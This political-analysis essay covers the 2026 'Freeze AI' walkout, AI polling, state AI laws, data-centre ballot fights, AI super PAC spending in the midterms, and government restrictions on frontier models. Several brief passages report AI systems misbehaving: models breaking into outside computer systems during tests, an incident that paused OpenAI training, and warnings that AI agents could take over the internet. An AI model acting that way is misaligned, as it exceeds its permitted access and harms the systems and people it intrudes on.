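A broader coalition organized a walkout on October 20 to "Freeze AI". The walkout's sponsor, Irreplaceable, had launched only in August. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded the group, and activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Gen-Z for Change and the consumer group Public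 Citizen.

The coalition was much more impressive than the turnout. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of participants at a state college north of New York City. Even if all 50 sites had drawn 200 people each, the total would have been 10,000. The organizers compare themselves to the nuclear freeze campaign, whose 1982 rally in New York drew at least 750,000.

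Irreplaceable asks for "a say, a stake and a slowdown", by which it means public control over how companies use AI, an economy that shares the gains, and no systems that threaten human existence. Its *Our Plan* sets out a slow campaign: recruit supporters in 2026, agree on a shared agenda in 2027, press candidates in 2028, and get binding federal rules enacted by January 1, 2030. The nuclear freeze campaign had a similar plan, but its supporters were impatient and did not follow it. Irreplaceable has a stronger reason to hurry, because rules in 2030 will come too late if Amodei is even roughly right about how soon a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

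On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The walkout came seven weeks later, so it can't have prompted the bill, but it gave the sponsors a group of supporters to cite.

### Is the alarm manufactured?

Eastman, a conservative blogger, considers the panic "manufactured". Critics had made similar charges for years, pointing to the wealthy donors who fund research and lobbying on AI risk. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear for its own benefit.

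This is partly true. Tallinn helps fund ControlAI, Anthropic's money supports candidates who favor stricter rules, and much of the alarming material on the walkout's website comes from current or former employees of AI companies. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. A company might benefit if its product sounds powerful, but it is less clear how an employee benefits from saying it may kill everyone.

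Even more money flows in the other direction. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that when tech workers and unions launched a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) in June 2026, it had $5 million, compared with more than $100 million from the industry. Many activists also distrust the companies accused of manufacturing their fears. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, for example, titled a 2026 piece *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*.

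The small crowds weaken the charge, since a well-funded operation to simulate a mass movement should have drawn more than two dozen people outside OpenAI. The donors have mostly paid for research and access to politicians, and public worry was already widespread before the walkout's organizers existed. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was still 50 percent in 2025.

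### What people worry about and what they vote on

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes the answers, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives more detail. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes an earlier AP-NORC survey on the environment. *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a CNBC report on data centers.

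| Survey | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | Importance of government action to keep AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
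| AP-NORC, published September 2026 | Concern about AI's environmental impact | 53% extremely or very concerned, up from 41% a year earlier |
| CNBC, published October 2026 | An AI data center near home | 63% against, 13% in favor |

The wording of poll questions matters because someone who thinks AI development is too fast may still not want to stop it. CNBC asked whether companies should pause or keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55 percent wanted companies to continue and 27 percent favored a pause. In the AP-NORC survey, 54 percent of all Republicans thought development was too fast. These figures can't be compared directly because they cover different groups, but they suggest that many Republicans who think development is too fast would not support a pause.

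AI also competes with other issues for voters' attention. *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (Sanders, Lodhi and Yoo, 2026), published on election day, reports that most of about 80,000 voters surveyed named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) puts the shares at about four in ten and three in ten, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including health care, immigration and AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

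Polls that record only each voter's top issue may understate AI's influence, because a voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill will probably answer "the economy". An issue can also decide a close race even if few voters rank it first. If 2 percent of voters switch from one party to the other because of a data center, the gap between the candidates changes by 4 percentage points.

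But voters who want AI to slow down need to know which party would slow it down, and most don't. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue, and even among people who identify with a party, only about half think their own party is better equipped to handle AI. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but Democrats could not count on their votes.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

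Some researchers and activists object to warnings about extinction because they think these distract from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, false information and lost jobs. If they are right, the two halves of the October coalition would be competing for limited public concern.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and specified their analysis in advance. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. They all then rated how much various risks worried them.

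Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people can worry about catastrophe and immediate harms at the same time. In their study, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

These results are good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to distribute. The harder version concerns legislators, editors and donors, who have limited time and money. A committee that spends a year on rogue AI may never get to software used in hiring, and no experiment with headlines can test that. The participants also answered soon after reading, so the results don't show what years of such headlines would do.

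The second result may be more useful to campaigners than the first, because people respond more readily to harm they can see now. European shoppers, for example, responded to the complaint that foreign companies were forcing GM food on them. The protesters who targeted OpenAI in San Francisco carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", neither of which is about extinction.

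### The vote to let states keep their AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. AI companies had complained about having to follow fifty sets of rules. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups objected to the clause. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting singers from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter. She abandoned it about a day later, saying it would not protect children and artists. On July 1 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

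The vote count overstates the opposition to the clause. Cruz himself voted to remove it because its defeat was already certain. A day earlier, he and Blackburn had still hoped to pass a compromise.

Organized pressure clearly contributed, since Blackburn publicly changed her mind after the groups she wanted to satisfy rejected her deal. It is harder to credit the wider public, because few people could have heard of one clause in a very long budget bill. The governors and attorneys general also had their own reason to object, since the clause would have taken power from them. Child-safety campaigners gave senators a popular reason to vote no, and state officials showed Republicans they could do so without betraying their party.

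Supporters of a federal override tried again in December 2025, when House leaders failed to attach one to the annual defense bill. Trump then signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress. He told them to leave alone the states' child safety laws and most of their rules on data centers. Child safety and data centers are two of the subjects that anger voters most, which suggests that the White House had noticed their anger. But zoning has always been a local matter, so the White House might have exempted data centers even without complaints.

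In this fight the campaigners had the easier task of stopping a new policy. Congress did nothing, so the state laws survived. The legislators who rejected an override did not pass national safety rules in its place.

### What the states passed

States wrote most of the binding American rules on AI, and the three best-known laws all lost some of their force along the way.

| Law | Main requirements | Changes under pressure |
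|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing must guard against discrimination | Legislators postponed it in 2025, from February to June 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, or face fines of up to $1 million | It replaced a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 |
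| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Large developers must have safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | The governor had the maximum fines cut from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones |

The public favored AI regulation in general, but company lobbying had a clearer effect on the wording of the laws. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Its supporters had published polls showing large majorities in favor, but several large companies opposed it. The next year, Newsom signed a law that relied mainly on disclosure. After New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower fines and moved the text closer to California's law.

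Still, companies failed to prevent a state law, which was what they wanted most. After his veto, Newsom appointed a panel of experts, and he would have found it awkward to reject a second, milder bill based partly on their advice. Public concern probably helped keep AI regulation on the agenda while the companies bargained over how much the law would cost them.

### Data centers

Local opposition to data centers has stopped more construction than any campaign about superintelligence. Residents complain about noise, water use, lost farmland and electricity bills. The research project Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of American projects that were delayed or blocked amid local opposition in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. Most of that sum came from delayed projects, and developers may have had other reasons for the delays.

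Ballot measures provide clearer evidence than candidate elections, in which voters have to weigh dozens of subjects at once. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026). Each measure asked a single question, and the answer had direct force. The 41 places were not typical, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Even so, the CNBC figures suggest that most other places would vote the same way. Most MAGA supporters want AI development to continue, but only 29 percent would accept a data center within ten miles of home, and 40 percent would oppose one.

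That combination of views suggests that local opposition is a weak way to slow AI. A town can protect its own water and land by turning away a data center, but the company can then build in the next county. Refusals slow AI only if so many places refuse that companies run short of sites. Similarly, a few countries' limits on CFCs would have achieved little if the factories had moved elsewhere. Refusing a data center also means giving up tax revenue, so some poor towns will accept projects that richer towns reject.

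Local refusals could still matter if they spread. Forty votes against data centers have already given politicians of both parties a reason to limit computing power. But residents who oppose a data center because of its noise may be satisfied if a quieter one is built elsewhere, which would not address fears of losing control of AI.

### Campaign money and the November elections

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI-related money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. According to The Next Web, AI super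 PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost. Leading the Future could hope that other legislators would take his defeat as a warning, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

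In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sledge (2026) had reported a few days earlier in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

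Super PACs can improve their win records by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked at both industries' spending together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

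Republicans did badly in 2026 whatever they thought about AI, so their losses don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress, but about four in ten voters told the AP's pollsters that they wanted their vote to express opposition to Trump. The Next Web also cites a tally in which most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those whom Public First supported because they favored safeguards. If voters had been choosing on AI policy, the ones who favored safeguards should have done better than the others.

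The Ohio Senate race raises the same problem. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. CBS News (2026) noted in its exit poll report that data centers had been an issue in the campaign and that people who opposed building them in their community voted for Brown. This could be true even if data centers changed no votes. Suppose half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and everyone votes for their own party. If 80 percent of the Democrats (the share CNBC found nationally) and 45 percent of the Republicans oppose a local data center, then 64 percent of opponents vote for the Democrat (80 out of every 125).

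To show that data centers changed votes, a researcher would need to compare similar districts with and without a planned data center, or survey the same voters before and after a project became known. Until someone does, the elections show only that industry money did not save unpopular candidates and that politicians saw opponents of data centers win. Some of those politicians will become more cautious about AI even if grocery prices decided the races.

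### Why the White House restricted AI models

The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation but imposed the year's most drastic restriction on an American developer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

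Protest is a poor explanation for any of this. Irreplaceable did not yet exist, and the employees' open letter, the September rallies and the walkout came later. The public was worried about AI in June, but it had been just as worried for three years without causing anything similar.

Company lobbying is a better explanation for the executive order than for what followed. An industry would ask for roughly what the order created, a voluntary framework without licenses, but no company lobbies to have its own best products withdrawn. A rival might lobby to have a competitor's products withdrawn, but OpenAI had to limit its own release too. OpenAI's restriction also counts against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic for supporting stricter rules.

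The choice of export controls suggests a national security motive, because governments use them to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. But rivalry with China cannot easily explain the whole episode either. A government that cared only about winning the race would have wanted American companies to use the best models as soon as possible. Officials more likely feared that the models would be misused, especially by foreign powers. On July 30, Anthropic began disclosing incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. That was too late to have persuaded anyone outside the government in June, although officials may have known of similar dangers.

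The records that could settle the matter are not public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration would not explain how its framework worked.

### Trump's changing tone

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies on September 29. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", and the Washington Examiner reported that the director of national intelligence would lead it. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed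 careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The president took a harder line against regulation sixteen days after the election in which his party lost Congress. If voters had caused his earlier, softer tone, that loss should have softened it further. This evidence is not decisive, because he cannot run again and so has less to fear from voters, and because he was speaking to foreigners. But the shift between September and early November does match the polls, which put his approval rating on AI at 31 percent just before he signed the accord.

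Security incidents explain the timing about equally well. The incident that led OpenAI to pause its most advanced training came in September, and an intelligence official is a natural choice to oversee that sort of danger. Trump's unpopularity and the security problem both gave him reason to sound concerned, but neither led him to accept binding rules, and he mentioned China whenever he explained why. Reagan's softer language eventually made a Soviet offer harder to refuse, but Trump has so far received no comparable offer.

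### The leaked Anthropic bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required a license for people who evaluate AI models. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove about a danger nobody has seen before. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

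Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's November plan was stricter than the bill on evaluators and on the power to block models.

Anthropic changed its position within about six weeks, and its promise to rewrite the bill was a direct reply to critics. Amodei's stricter plan is less certain evidence of their influence. He had already called for a slowdown in September, and Anthropic may have offered Congress a modest bill because it expected one to pass. An essay also commits Anthropic to less than a bill would, so the rewritten bill will be a better test of the critics' influence.

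The people who forced the promise were mostly specialists who could read a draft law and explain what was missing. Anthropic was also unusually responsive to pressure. It recruits staff and attracts customers partly through its reputation for caution, so it had more to lose from their criticism than a company that had never claimed to be careful.
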